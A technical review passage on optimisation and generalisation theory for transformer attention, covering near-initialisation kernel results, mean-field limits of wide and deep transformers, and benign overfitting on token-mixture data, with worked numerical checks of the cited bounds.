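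In experiments, two-layer networks with Gaussian attention learned faster and reached higher test accuracy than those with softmax, both on film reviews and on a visual task of tracing paths. Plots of the loss surface around the trained query and key matrices also looked more rugged with softmax. The plots show only two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they are weak evidence about local minima.

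### A guarantee for classification

Deora and colleagues treat binary classification with logistic loss, and they bound the loss on new data as well as the training loss. Their network is a single layer of H softmax heads. Gradient descent updates a merged query-key matrix and a matrix of output weights in each head. In place of full rank, they use their bound on negative curvature, which tightens as the number of heads grows. If no token is longer than R, the bound at any weights θ is

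smallest eigenvalue of ∇²L̂(θ) ≥ −(β/√H) · L̂(θ),

where β is of order d²√l · R⁵ times the norm of the largest head's weights.

The second derivative of the loss has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the logistic loss, which is convex, so this part has no negative eigenvalues. The other is the slope of the logistic loss times the curvature of the network. The heads do not interact inside the network, and each enters with a factor 1/√H, so the network's curvature is at most of order 1/√H. The slope of the logistic loss is never larger in magnitude than the loss itself, which explains the factor L̂(θ) and means that the surface becomes more nearly convex as the training loss falls.

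The proof compares gradient descent with a reference network θ′ at distance r from the start. Let b be the norm of the largest head in the reference. If

√H ≥ C · d²√l · R⁵ · b · r³

for a suitable constant C and the step size η is small enough, then after t steps

L̂(θₜ) ≤ 2L̂(θ′) + 5r²/(4ηt).

The trained weights also stay within 4r of their random start, so a good reference has a low training loss and lies close to that start.

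For new data, Deora and colleagues use algorithmic stability. Imagine repeating the training with one example left out. If the two runs end with similar weights, that example had little influence, and the network cannot have memorised it. In a convex problem, a suitably small gradient step does not push two runs further apart. Here it can, but only by a factor of 1 plus a term proportional to the current loss divided by √H. The missing example adds a further push of order η/n times its own loss. Both effects fade as the loss falls, and the final bound on the expected gap is

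E[L(θₜ) − L̂(θₜ)] ≤ (4/n) · E[2t · L̂(θ′) + 9r²/(4η)].

The bound does not count weights or measure the flexibility of all possible networks, so it does not grow with H.

### Separability at the start

A good reference exists if the linearised network can separate the training data. Deora and colleagues require a direction v of length √2 with

yᵢ · ⟨∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), v⟩ ≥ γ for every training example.

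The number γ > 0 is the NTK margin. Suppose also that the starting outputs lie between −B and B. Then moving the weights a distance of about (2B + log t)/γ along v raises the output for the correct label to about log t on every example, so the logistic loss is at most about 1/t. The network with these new weights is the reference network.

With t = n steps, the training loss and the expected loss on new data are both of order

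(log n)²/(γ²ηn).

The misclassification probability therefore falls at the same rate, which is 1/n ignoring logarithmic factors. This is much faster than Kohler and Krzyżak's rate for noisy labels, which is n^(−1/6) at best. The faster rate depends on the strong assumption that almost every possible training sample is separable, which excludes random label noise.

The number of heads has to grow like log⁶ n, because the condition on √H contains r³ and r grows like log n. For n = 1,000 this is about 10⁵, far below the number of transformers that Kohler and Krzyżak need. But the full requirement is of order

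d⁴ · l · R¹⁰ · log⁶ n/γ⁶.

With d = 64, l = 100 and R = γ = 1, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ heads.

The loss bound contains 1/η, which adds another large factor because the step size η must be below a constant divided by d^4.5 · l^1.5 · R¹³ · r⁴. For the same values, with B = 1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound on the generalisation gap falls below log 2 only at around 10²³ examples. Log 2 is the loss of a classifier that gives both classes equal probability.

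### One random gradient step on a token mixture

Deora and colleagues show that separability can hold for one model of the data. In this model, a fixed vector μ₊ marks the positive class and another, μ₋, marks the negative class. In each input, a fraction ζ of the tokens equal the vector for the correct class. The rest are drawn from M irrelevant vectors, with some noise added. All these vectors are orthogonal and have the same length S.

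The analysis cannot show that all-zero weights are a good start, so training first takes one gradient step from zero. At zero, every head averages the tokens equally, and the output weights are zero, so changing the attention has no effect on the output. The first step therefore leaves the attention matrices at zero. It moves the output weights towards a multiple of μ₊ − μ₋, the right direction for separating the classes. The error in this direction shrinks as the sample used for the step grows.

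The sign of this step is random for each head, so about half of the heads push the output towards the correct class and half push it away, and their contributions largely cancel. Without this cancellation, the combined output would grow like √H and break the condition on the starting outputs. The gradient for the attention matrices is now nonzero. Moving attention towards the relevant tokens helps in heads with the right sign, and moving it away helps in the others. A second phase trains all the weights on fresh examples.

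Suppose one of ten tokens is relevant, S = 1, M = 7, there is no noise, and the sample for the first step is very large. The formula for the resulting margin then gives 0.229, of which 0.224 comes from the output weights acting on a plain average of the tokens and 0.006 from the attention matrices. The attention part grows with S⁴, so it matters more for longer tokens.

A network that attended only to the relevant token would have a margin of 2.24 in this example, because the nine irrelevant tokens would no longer dilute the margin. This is why Deora and colleagues consider the NTK margin suboptimal. A margin about ten times larger would reduce the loss bound by a factor of about 95. However, their claim that full attention always has the larger margin fails for very long tokens. By their own formulas, the NTK margin is larger in this example once S exceeds about 7.

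The theorem cannot use such a network as its reference. To leave less than 1% of the attention on irrelevant tokens, the construction needs an attention matrix of norm 73 in every head. With H heads, the distance from zero is then 73√H, and the condition on the heads would require √H to exceed the cube of that distance, which is impossible for any number of heads. Deora and colleagues show that rescaling the weights or the network's output with H does not help either. They leave open whether gradient descent reaches weights with the larger margin.

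### A number of heads logarithmic in the sample size

Arda and colleagues need neither a positive definite kernel matrix nor separable classes. They assume instead that the labels come from a target function that the kernel can represent easily. Each of their H heads has its own attention matrix Wᵢ and one hidden unit, and uses a single query q for the whole input, such as the vector of a classification token. The output is

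f(X) = (1/√H) · Σ cᵢ σ(⟨uᵢ, aᵢ(X)⟩),

where aᵢ(X) is the attention-weighted average of the tokens in head i and σ is a smooth, bounded function. Projected gradient descent updates cᵢ, uᵢ and Wᵢ on the squared loss and keeps each of them within a distance of order 1/√H of its start. The heads start in pairs with opposite signs, so the initial output is exactly zero.

The target is the first-order change in the output of infinitely many random heads when a rule assigns each head a small shift of its weights. The rule is the same for all sample sizes, and no shift exceeds a fixed limit. A network with H heads can apply the rule to its own heads, and random variation between heads causes an error of order 1/√H.

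With D = d + log(H/δ), the average of the weights over t steps has a training loss of at most a constant times

D²/√t + √(D log(n/δ)/H) + √(D³/H),

except with a probability of order δ. The first term is the optimisation error and falls more slowly with t than the geometric rate of Wu and colleagues. The second is the error of copying the target with finitely many heads. The third comes from treating the network as linear.

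The sample size appears only in the second term, because the copy has to be accurate on all n training inputs at once. With d = 64, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, making the first and third terms 0.1 each takes about 5 × 10⁹ steps and 6 × 10⁷ heads. The second term is then 0.004 for 10,000 examples and 0.005 for a million. The bound depends on n logarithmically, but the dimension determines the size of the network.

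The bound does not depend on the number of tokens. The gradient for an attention matrix depends on the tokens through their covariance under the attention weights, and if no token is longer than 1, the sum of the variances is at most 1 however many tokens there are. In recurrent networks, which process tokens one after another, the comparable bounds can grow exponentially with length. But the transformer bound is independent of length only for a fixed limit on the shifts. If a task gets harder with longer inputs, its target may need larger shifts, which increase the hidden constant.

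The theorem covers regression without label noise and bounds only the training loss. A bound on the loss for new data seems provable, because a linear model with weights in a small ball has a Rademacher complexity of order 1/√n, and the network differs from such a model by at most order 1/√H. Arda and colleagues do not derive one.

| Work | Loss | Size required, without constants | What the theorem bounds |
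|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Squared | Width n³ | Training loss, geometric decrease |
| Song and colleagues | Squared | H · d ≥ n · l | Training loss, geometric decrease |
| Deora and colleagues | Logistic | log⁶ n heads | Training and expected loss, order 1/n after n steps |
| Arda and colleagues | Squared | log n heads | Training loss, order 1/√t + 1/√H |

All four main theorems concern a single attention layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* proves convergence for any number of softmax layers trained together. The excess loss falls geometrically in the number of steps, down to a term of order 1/n. The task is linear regression on Gaussian data, and the algorithm is a modified gradient descent that rescales each layer's weights, so the result does not extend to ordinary training of a classifier.

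### How much the attention can change

In the setting of Arda and colleagues, no head can learn to focus on a single token. Each attention matrix moves by at most ρ/√H, where ρ is the chosen radius and H is the number of heads. With ρ = 3 and 10,000 heads, that limit is 0.03. Tokens and queries have length at most 1, so no score changes by more than 0.03, and no attention weight changes by more than about 6% of its starting value. A token that starts with 1% of a head's attention ends with at most 1.06%. The output can still change noticeably, because the small changes in thousands of heads add up.

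The attention also changes little in the other theorems. In the proof by Wu and colleagues, the estimates limit the change in the scores to order 1/√n at the required width, with the token dimension and the input length treated as constants. In the classification theorem, with n = 1,000 and B = γ = 1, the reference is at distance 8.9, and the root-mean-square movement of a head is at most about 0.05 even with all the dimension factors set to 1.

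Several of the guarantees would also hold if the attention matrices were frozen. Wu and colleagues use only the gradient of the output weights to show that the loss decreases, and Song and colleagues prove convergence with frozen queries and keys. On the token mixture, a plain average already separates the classes, so training the output weights alone would give a guarantee of the same form with a slightly smaller margin. Training only these weights resembles the representation guessing of Kohler and Krzyżak, but with far fewer random parts.

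The general theorems of Deora and colleagues and of Arda and colleagues allow attention to contribute more. In both, the kernel includes the gradients with respect to the attention matrices, and for some data these might achieve a margin or fit a target that the remaining weights cannot. Neither paper gives an example of such data. Even with such data, training would only combine many slightly adjusted random attention patterns.

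In real training, the weights do not stay near their random start. In the digit experiment of Wu and colleagues, the attention pattern changed a lot between the start and the end of training. On synthetic data, they found that the kernel changed quickly in the first steps and then settled, and that it changed less in wider networks. Concentrated attention requires large score differences, and a network that starts with small weights has to move far from its start to produce them.

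## Infinitely wide and deep transformers

In the near-initialisation regime, a network adds up the outputs of H heads and divides by √H, so each head only has to change slightly. Dividing by H instead makes the output an average. To change that average by 1, each head must change its output by about 1, however many heads there are. With 10,000 heads, each head's weights then move a distance of about 1 instead of 0.01. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* that dividing by H lets a network learn features, whereas dividing by √H leaves them as they were at the start. But the linear approximation around the starting weights no longer holds when dividing by H, so proofs need another way to describe training.

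### A distribution over weights

Take a two-layer network with H hidden units:

f(x) = (1/H) · (c₁σ(u₁x) + … + c_Hσ(u_Hx)).

The order of the units doesn't matter. The output depends only on which pairs θ = (c, u) occur and how often, in other words on a probability distribution ρ over weights. The mean-field limit allows any such distribution, including continuous ones, and turns the sum into an integral:

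f(x) = ∫ c σ(ux) dρ(c, u).

The output is linear in ρ, though not in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in ρ. In the earlier model f = u·v·x, the midpoint of the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) had a higher loss than either. But averaging the outputs of many such units, half with weights (1, 1) and half with weights (−1, −1), still gives 1 at x = 1.

Gradient descent also has a counterpart. Let Ψ(θ) be the rate at which the loss changes when ρ gains a little more mass at θ. Each unit moves downhill on Ψ, and the distribution obeys

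∂ρ/∂τ = div(ρ ∇Ψ),

where τ is training time. This partial differential equation expresses that units move continuously and never appear or vanish. All units share the landscape Ψ, which changes as they move. Mathematicians call this a Wasserstein gradient flow, after a distance between distributions that measures how far mass must travel to turn one into the other.

Convexity in ρ alone does not guarantee that the flow finds the lowest loss, because each unit's weights can only change continuously. If all units in the example start at (0, 0), the slope of Ψ is zero and no unit moves. If the starting weights vary, so that some units have u + v ≠ 0, training can raise the average output and the loss tends to zero. Global convergence proofs for shallow networks often rely on varied starting weights.

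### One attention layer

The output of a single attention layer is also an average over heads, so it is linear in ρ. Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, use this to prove global convergence for one layer with a convex loss. Their training adds weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and random noise of strength β, which lets heads cross from one valley of the landscape to another. The flow then minimises

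F(ρ) = loss + weight decay + β ∫ ρ log ρ,

which has a single minimiser ρ*. After training time τ,

F(ρ_τ) − F(ρ*) ≤ exp(−2βκτ) · (F(ρ₀) − F(ρ*)).

The number κ is a log-Sobolev constant, which measures how quickly the heads' noisy motion would settle if the current landscape stayed fixed. Liu and Herty assume that κ stays above a positive bound throughout training, and note that strong enough weight decay ensures this. But decay that strong gives the landscape a single minimum. As the noise goes to zero, all heads gather there, and the layer can do no more than one head. With weaker decay there may be several minima, and crossing a barrier of height b between them takes time of order exp(b/β). For b = 1, that is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

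The theorem fixes one input and lets only its label vary. Extending the convexity argument to many inputs is easy, since an average of convex functions is convex. The assumption that the slope of Ψ changes at a bounded rate over all possible weights is more restrictive. Liu and Herty give softmax attention as an example, but ordinary attention heads don't satisfy the assumption. A head multiplies its attention average by a value matrix, and the larger that matrix, the faster the slope for the queries changes, so no single constant bounds the rate for all weights. Heads that smoothly cap their weights would satisfy the assumption.

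### Why depth is harder

With a second layer, the output is no longer linear in ρ. Suppose the input is a single token, the number 1. Each head can attend only to that token, so it multiplies the token by its value weight v. One layer with a residual connection outputs 1 + v̄, where v̄ is the average of v over the heads. Two layers with the same distribution of weights output (1 + v̄)². If the target is 4, distributions with v̄ = 1 and v̄ = −3 both fit perfectly. An equal mixture of them has v̄ = −1, so it outputs 0 and has a loss of 8 (half the squared error). The gradient there is also zero for every head, however varied the weights are, although a small change to v̄ would let training continue.

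Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*, prove a conditional global result for deep networks without this convexity. Their encoder has L blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Each layer adds the average output of its H heads or units, divided by 2L, to the tokens. As L and H grow, the token matrix Z changes smoothly with depth t, which runs from 0 to 1:

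dZ/dt = ½ ∫ (f(Z, θ) + h(Z, w)) dρₜ(θ, w).

Here f is the output of an attention head with weights θ, and h is the output of a feedforward unit with weights w. Every depth has its own distribution ρₜ. Training is gradient flow on the expected squared loss plus weight decay with coefficient λ.

Earlier proofs for deep networks required full homogeneity, meaning that scaling all the weights of a unit scales its output in a simple way. Softmax lacks this property, so Gao and colleagues require it only for some of the weights. For an attention head, it is enough that doubling the value matrix doubles the output, whatever the query-key matrix is. They also weaken the usual smoothness condition. A unit's gradient may change by at most a multiple of the distance its weights move, but that multiple may grow with the size of the weights, and the bound only has to hold on average over inputs. This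 weaker condition allows for the kinks in ReLU units.

The gradient itself must grow at most in proportion to the weights. An attention head with a merged query-key matrix and a merged value-output matrix meets this condition. Gibson and Reisinger (2026) point out in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* that with four separate matrices, the gradient can grow like the cube of the weights.

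### How close a finite network stays to the limit

Gao and colleagues bound the difference between the outputs of the finite and the infinite network. Up to any fixed training time τ, it is at most

C · (1/L + √((δ + log(L + 1))/H))

with probability at least 1 − 3exp(−δ) over the random start. Take C = 1 and a probability of 95%. With 100 blocks and 10,000 heads per layer, the bound is 0.04. With 12 blocks and 12 heads it is 0.83, which says little about a network with outputs around 1. The constant C also depends on τ and may grow exponentially with it.

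### A global minimum, if training settles

The second theorem of Gao and colleagues concerns long training. For every ε > 0 there is a time τ₀ after which the expected squared loss, halved as usual, stays below

ε + C₁ · (1/L + √((δ + log(L + 1))/H)) + C₂λ,

again with probability at least 1 − 3exp(−δ). With small weight decay and enough blocks and heads, the loss can therefore come close to zero.

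If we ignore weight decay, Ψ must be flat wherever the distribution that training approaches has mass. Suppose that at one depth this mass covers a set of units whose combinations can approximate any continuous change to the tokens. If some change would reduce the loss, then some unit in the set would also reduce it, and Ψ could not be flat. Therefore no such change exists, and no error remains.

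This requires the flow to converge, the weights to stay bounded, and the final distribution to include the rich set of units. Gao and colleagues assume all three, acknowledge that they are hard to justify, and leave a detailed check to later research. The theorem gives no estimate of τ₀. C₂ depends on the bound on the weights, so a smaller λ helps only if that bound doesn't have to increase as λ shrinks.

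Another problem is that the richness assumption, as printed, requires combinations of attention heads, or of feedforward units, to approximate every continuous function from token sequences to token sequences. Softmax heads alone cannot represent functions that depend on token order, and neither can Yun and colleagues' encoders without position vectors. A weaker assumption might be enough for attention, since position codes in the data distinguish the tokens, but it would not fix the feedforward alternative. Gao and colleagues cite the well-known approximation power of two-layer networks, but those networks process the whole input at once, whereas a feedforward unit in an encoder processes one token at a time.

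### Deep networks that start close to a solution

Barboni and colleagues study an infinitely deep encoder with only softmax attention, trained by gradient flow on n examples. They don't assume that training converges. They fix the key matrix and add a trainable bias to the queries. If the value matrices are bounded at initialization, they prove that the flow exists for all time and is unique.

Their convergence theorem uses the neural tangent kernel of the value matrices. Let λ₀ be its smallest eigenvalue at the start, averaged over depth. If the starting loss is below C(λ₀/n)³, then after training time τ the loss is at most exp(−Cλ₀τ/n) times its starting value.

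The cube comes from bounding how far the weights travel. While the kernel stays positive, the squared gradient norm of the loss is at least m times the loss, where m is of order λ₀/n. Gradient flow then moves the weights a total distance of at most 2√(starting loss/m). The kernel is guaranteed to stay positive only within a distance of order λ₀/n from the initial weights. The weights stay within that distance if the starting loss is at most of order (λ₀/n)³.

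For 1,000 examples, with λ₀ = C = 1, the starting loss must be below 10⁻⁹. Barboni and colleagues focus on networks whose value matrices all start at zero, so the networks initially return their input unchanged. If the output coordinate for the label starts at 0 and the targets are 1 and −1, the starting loss is 0.5. A classifier only needs the right sign, so one could use the targets 0.00004 and −0.00004, and the theorem would apply. But the weights would then move by only about 0.001. This proof keeps the weights near their starting values, although the mean-field model allows them to move far.

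Barboni and colleagues show that the kernel is positive with probability one for finite sets of tokens drawn independently from a continuous distribution. It is sufficient that no difference between two tokens of one input equals a difference between two tokens of another. Text often violates this condition, for example when two film reviews have the same two words in the same positions, though the kernel may still be positive. With finitely many heads, positivity also requires H · d to be at least the total number of distinct tokens across the training inputs, much as in the single-layer theorem of Song and colleagues.

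They also present the result as covering inputs with infinitely many tokens, such as a uniform distribution over a cube. But λ₀, as they define it, is zero for these inputs, so the condition on the starting loss can never hold. Every head gives nearly the same output at two nearly identical tokens, so the kernel hardly separates them, and a continuum contains pairs that are arbitrarily close. Even in a finite set, two tokens of the same input at distance 0.01 limit λ₀ to order 10⁻⁴, which lowers the permitted starting loss by a factor of about 10¹².

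Liu and Herty's theorem for deep networks is also local. It assumes squared loss, a small initial loss, the same weight distribution at every depth, and a kernel that is positive and changes smoothly with ρ. As stated, it covers only one input with one target, so the network doesn't need to distinguish between inputs. They consider it an open problem whether deep transformers converge globally or can get stuck in bad local minima.

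### Discrete steps with AdamW

Practitioners usually train transformers with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients and shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Gibson and Reisinger analyse AdamW as used in practice, with discrete steps on small random batches. Their encoder has only attention layers, without normalisation, and its initial weights are drawn independently from a bounded distribution.

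Weight decay keeps the weights bounded no matter how long training lasts. Suppose a rescaled step changes a weight by at most η, and decay subtracts ηλ times the weight. Any weight with magnitude above 1/λ must then shrink. For λ = 0.1, this limit is 10.

After any fixed number of steps, the token vectors of the finite and the infinite network differ by at most

C · (1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) √H))

in root mean square over the random start. For 12 layers and 12 heads, this is 0.21 with C = 1. More layers reduce the error due to a small number of heads, because the random deviations of different layers partly cancel. The bound holds for all inputs of limited size at once, including ones that were not in the training data, and C does not depend on the number of tokens. It does depend on the number of steps.

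The theorem compares two networks trained in the same way and does not show that either reaches a low loss. One also cannot simply combine it with the global theorem of Gao and colleagues. Their proof requires the two networks to be close only until τ₀, because gradient flow never increases the loss plus the weight-decay penalty after that. Training with AdamW is not guaranteed to keep this sum from increasing.

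### What a classifier gains

| Result | Training | Data | Size required | Low loss guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Herty, one layer | Continuous flow with noise | One input | Infinitely many heads | Yes, from any start, as the noise vanishes |
| Gao and colleagues | Continuous flow with weight decay | Whole distribution | Large, no figure | If the flow converges to a rich distribution |
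| Barboni and colleagues | Continuous flow | n examples | Infinite depth | From a very low starting loss |
| Liu and Herty, deep | Continuous flow | One input | Infinite depth | From a low starting loss |
| Gibson and Reisinger | Discrete AdamW steps | Random batches | Error rate in L and H | No |

Only the theorem of Gao and colleagues leads directly to a bound on misclassification. Code the labels as 0 and 1. Random label noise adds a constant to the expected squared loss and leaves its gradient unchanged, so the flow behaves as if each input came with its posterior probability m(x) as the target. If m satisfies the theorem's smoothness condition and the remaining loss is r, the plug-in inequality gives

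excess error ≤ 2√(2r).

For r = 0.005, that is at most 20 percentage points. But the flow uses the exact expected loss, as though the sample were infinite. For a finite sample of distinct inputs, the theorem bounds the training loss, and a training loss near zero means the network has fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Gao and colleagues list the generalisation error as an open question.

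The local theorem of Barboni and colleagues bounds only training loss, and its proof doesn't cover logistic loss. The proof requires a loss whose squared slope is at least a constant times the loss. The ratio of squared slope to loss is 2 for squared loss, but it tends to zero for logistic loss as the fit improves. At an output of 5 with the correct sign, the logistic loss is 0.0067 and its squared slope is 0.000045, a ratio of 0.0067.

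Gibson and Reisinger's conditions do allow logistic loss, and their bound can show that the finite and infinite networks make the same prediction. For example, if the infinite network's output is 0.3 away from the decision threshold and the two outputs differ by at most 0.2, both networks predict the same class. The finite network's accuracy then follows from the infinite network's, but none of these theorems establishes the accuracy of an infinite network trained with AdamW.

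## Learning from data made of relevant and irrelevant tokens

The theorems on infinitely wide networks assume little about the data, so they don't show which tokens a trained encoder attends to. Other theorists choose an explicit data distribution, in which some tokens carry information about the label and the rest are distraction or noise, and track the weights of a finite-width network through training. Deora and colleagues' token mixture is such a distribution, but their theorem requires the weights to stay close to their initial values.

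Suppose that every film review has ten words. One is "excellent" or "dreadful", depending on the verdict, and the other nine are random words unrelated to it. A plain average gives the decisive word a weight of one tenth. Training can raise that weight towards one, and because the theorist chose the distribution of reviews, they can prove how quickly this happens and how many reviews it takes.

The approach can therefore cover attention that changes a lot, and it expresses sample sizes through quantities with a clear meaning, such as the share of relevant words. However, the theorems assume an invented data distribution, and their numbers apply only to data drawn from it. Real reviews don't fit this distribution, because "not" can reverse the meaning of "excellent" and no single vector appears unchanged in every favourable review.

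### A majority vote among patterns

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models each token as a slightly noisy copy of one of M patterns. Only the first two patterns affect the label, which is 1 if the input contains more copies of the first than of the second, and −1 if it contains fewer. Copies of the more frequent of these two patterns are called label-relevant tokens, and copies of the other are called confusion tokens. Let α be the average share of label-relevant tokens.

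The network has one softmax attention head, a layer of m ReLU units and an output layer, and it averages its output over the tokens. Stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), trains the query, key and value matrices and the ReLU weights. The loss is zero when the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The output weights stay fixed at their random initial values of ±1/√m.

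Leaving out constants, the theorem requires

- a width m of at least M² log n,
- η^(−3/5)/α steps of size η,
- at least 1/(α − e)² examples,

where e grows with the noise in the tokens and the error in the initial value vectors. The relevant tokens must also outnumber the confusion tokens by a margin that grows with these errors. Then, with probability at least 0.99, the expected hinge loss on new data is exactly zero. Li and colleagues call this zero generalisation error. It is stronger than a zero gap between training and expected loss, because it means that the network labels every new input correctly.

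If e is negligible, halving the share of relevant tokens from 0.2 to 0.1 quadruples the required number of examples, from 25 to 100 units, where the unit is an unknown constant. It also doubles the number of steps. Errors make the increase in examples steeper. With e = 0.05, the requirement rises from about 44 to 400 units, a factor of nine.

Discarding irrelevant tokens lowers the requirement. If 20 of 100 image patches are relevant and preprocessing removes 40 of the other 80, α rises from 0.2 to 0.33 and the requirement falls by a factor of 2.8.

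If the query and key matrices are frozen at their initial values and errors are negligible, the amount of data required becomes proportional to 1/α⁴, so halving α takes sixteen times as much data. Li and colleagues concede that both requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so the comparison does not strictly prove that training the attention saves data. They consider the comparison fair because they derived both requirements with the same technique.

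Neither the token dimension nor the number of patterns appears in the sample size, because the initial model already encodes most of what it would otherwise have to learn. Before training, the value matrix must map the M patterns to nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, with an error of at most order 1/M. The query and key matrices must do the same with an error below 1/2. For the two patterns that determine the label, queries and keys must also point in nearly the same direction. The network can therefore distinguish all the patterns before training, and tokens with a decisive pattern already attend more to other copies of it. The theorem describes the fine-tuning of a good encoder and does not explain how pretraining produces one.

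The claim of exactly zero loss should also be treated with some caution. Zero hinge loss requires an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, even when the vote is almost tied, but the conditions restrict only the average shares of relevant and confusion tokens. The claim is more plausible if every input has roughly the average shares.

### How the attention concentrates

With an ideal initial model, a relevant token gives a score of 1 to other copies of its pattern and 0 to everything else. If the relevant share is 0.2, the relevant tokens receive

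0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 40%

of its attention, where e is now the number 2.718. During training, some of the ReLU units come to respond to the positive pattern and others to the negative one. Gradient descent then lengthens the queries and keys of these two patterns and leaves those of the other patterns almost unchanged. Longer queries and keys mean larger scores. At a score of 5, the relevant tokens receive 97% of the attention, and at a score of 10 they receive 99.98%. Li and colleagues show that the lengths grow from 1 to the order of the logarithm of the number of steps.

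They state that every token's attention concentrates on the relevant tokens in this way, which cannot be true if the inputs contain confusion tokens. Suppose that 30% of the tokens in positive inputs have the first decisive pattern and 20% have the second, and that negative inputs have the reverse. A token with an irrelevant pattern gives each decisive pattern the same score in both classes, because a score depends only on the two tokens involved. If it scores one pattern higher, it favours the confusion tokens in one of the classes. If it scores them equally, the relevant tokens receive at most 30/(30 + 20) = 60% of its attention. No choice of scores gives more than 60% in both classes.

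The statement can still hold for the relevant tokens' own attention, and for all tokens if there are no confusion tokens. The classifier may work either way, because it averages its output over all tokens and relevant tokens outnumber confusion tokens.

### Signal and noise

Simpler data remove the need for a good initial model. In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) train the query, key and value matrices by gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from small random values, and keep only the final output vector fixed. As in Deora and colleagues' token mixture, one of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, μ₊ or μ₋, marks the class. Only one token of each input carries this signal, and the others are Gaussian noise perpendicular to both vectors.

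The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise token. Whether the network generalises depends on n · SNR². This is because of how each gradient step changes a token's contribution, which is the amount the token would add to the output if it received all the attention. The same signal appears in about half of the examples, so their effects on its contribution add up, while a noise token occurs in only one example.

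With a signal of length 1, noise tokens of length 5 and nearly uniform attention, the signal's contribution grows at a rate proportional to 1/2, and a noise token's at a rate proportional to 25/n. For n = 100, where n · SNR² is 4, the rates are 0.5 and 0.25, and the network mainly learns the signal. For n = 10, where n · SNR² is 0.4, the rates are 0.5 and 2.5, and the network mainly memorises noise.

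The theorem covers two cases, and in both the training loss falls below any chosen target ε. If n · SNR² is above some constant, the expected loss on new data is close to zero, so the overfitting is benign. If n · SNR² is below a smaller constant, the expected loss on new data stays above a positive constant, so the overfitting is harmful.

The boundary that Jiang and colleagues call sharp is sharp only up to constants. Their proof of the benign case requires n · SNR² to exceed 1,500 · l³ for inputs with l tokens. This threshold is 12,000 for two tokens and about 6 million for 16, but in their simulation with 16 tokens the boundary was near 1,000.

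The required dimensions are also far larger than those used in practice. For n = 100, SNR = 1 and ε = 0.1, queries and keys need about 10⁶ entries and tokens about 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithms. In such a high-dimensional space, the noise tokens of different examples are almost perpendicular, so memorising one hardly affects the others.

In the first of three training stages in the benign case, the signal's contribution grows until it is at least 3l times as large as that of any noise token. From then on, attention and values reinforce each other. With softmax, a gradient step raises the score of a token whose contribution is above the attention-weighted average and lowers the score of one below it. If two tokens have contributions 1 and 0 and receive equal attention, the average is 0.5, so the first gains attention and the second loses it. More attention to the signal then makes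 its contribution grow faster.

During the second stage, the outputs are still close to zero and the slope of the logistic loss stays near −1/2. The signal's contribution therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, while the differences in attention scores grow only logarithmically. By the end of this stage, almost all attention in the training examples is on the signal. In the third stage, the slope moves toward zero, which slows learning, and the loss reaches ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

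Attention may be less concentrated in a new input, because training never adjusted the scores for its noise tokens. The classifier still works because the value matrix responds mainly to the signal. The proof also assumes that one noise token in each input has a standard deviation 5√l times that of the others. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their technique relies heavily on this assumption.

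### Training against perturbed inputs

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) extend this model to adversarial training in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. An adversary can move each token by a distance of up to τ to maximize the loss. They train the same matrices from a random start on the logistic loss of the perturbed inputs, again with a fixed output vector. All noise tokens now have the same strength.

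If the maximum length of the perturbations, τ, is at most of order S/log d_h, where S is the length of the signal and d_h is the dimension of the queries, training proceeds much as it would without them. For d_h = 10⁶, this allows perturbations of up to about 7% of the signal's length, ignoring constants. If τ is larger but still at most a constant fraction of S, the perturbations cancel the updates to the attention. The attention then stays nearly uniform, and the network behaves like a linear model.

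In both cases, the misclassification probability on perturbed new inputs is at most

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/S)²).

If C · d · SNR² = 20, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for unperturbed inputs (τ = 0), 0.7% when τ is half the signal's length, and 45% when τ is four fifths of it.

Trained attention is not necessary for robustness here, since the bound is the same in both cases, but it reduces the amount of data the theorem requires. With trained attention, n · SNR² only has to exceed a constant, while with uniform attention it has to be of order 1/ε. For a target loss of 0.01, the theorem therefore requires about a hundred times as many examples with uniform attention.

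### Wrong labels in the training sample

Benign overfitting usually means that a classifier fits wrong labels and still predicts well. The theorems above all assume correct labels, so their classifiers can fit the training sample perfectly by learning the true rule. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, make this objection to the result of Jiang and colleagues and consider label noise essential for studying whether a perfect fit conflicts with generalisation.

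Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, add label noise to a two-token version of the signal model and drop the condition that the noise is perpendicular to the signals. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the query, key and value matrices from random initial values. The paper describes the output vector as learnable too, but the update rules do not include it. As printed, the definition of the data makes the signal follow the flipped label instead of the true one. That would mean there is no label noise, so the definition probably contains a slip.

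In the benign regime, they bound the misclassification probability separately for each stage. During the last stage, which begins at step T₂, the bound is

flip rate + exp(c − c′ · η⁴(t − T₂)⁴ · S⁶ · SNR²/σ²),

where c and c′ are constants, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and S is again the signal's length. The bound appears to fall rapidly towards the flip rate. However, the stage lasts only on the order of 1/(ηεS²) steps, and the token dimension must be at least n⁴/ε⁴. If we insert both and set σ = 1, the term with c′ never exceeds the order of 1/n⁴. The bound then hardly changes during the stage and does not show that the error approaches the flip rate.

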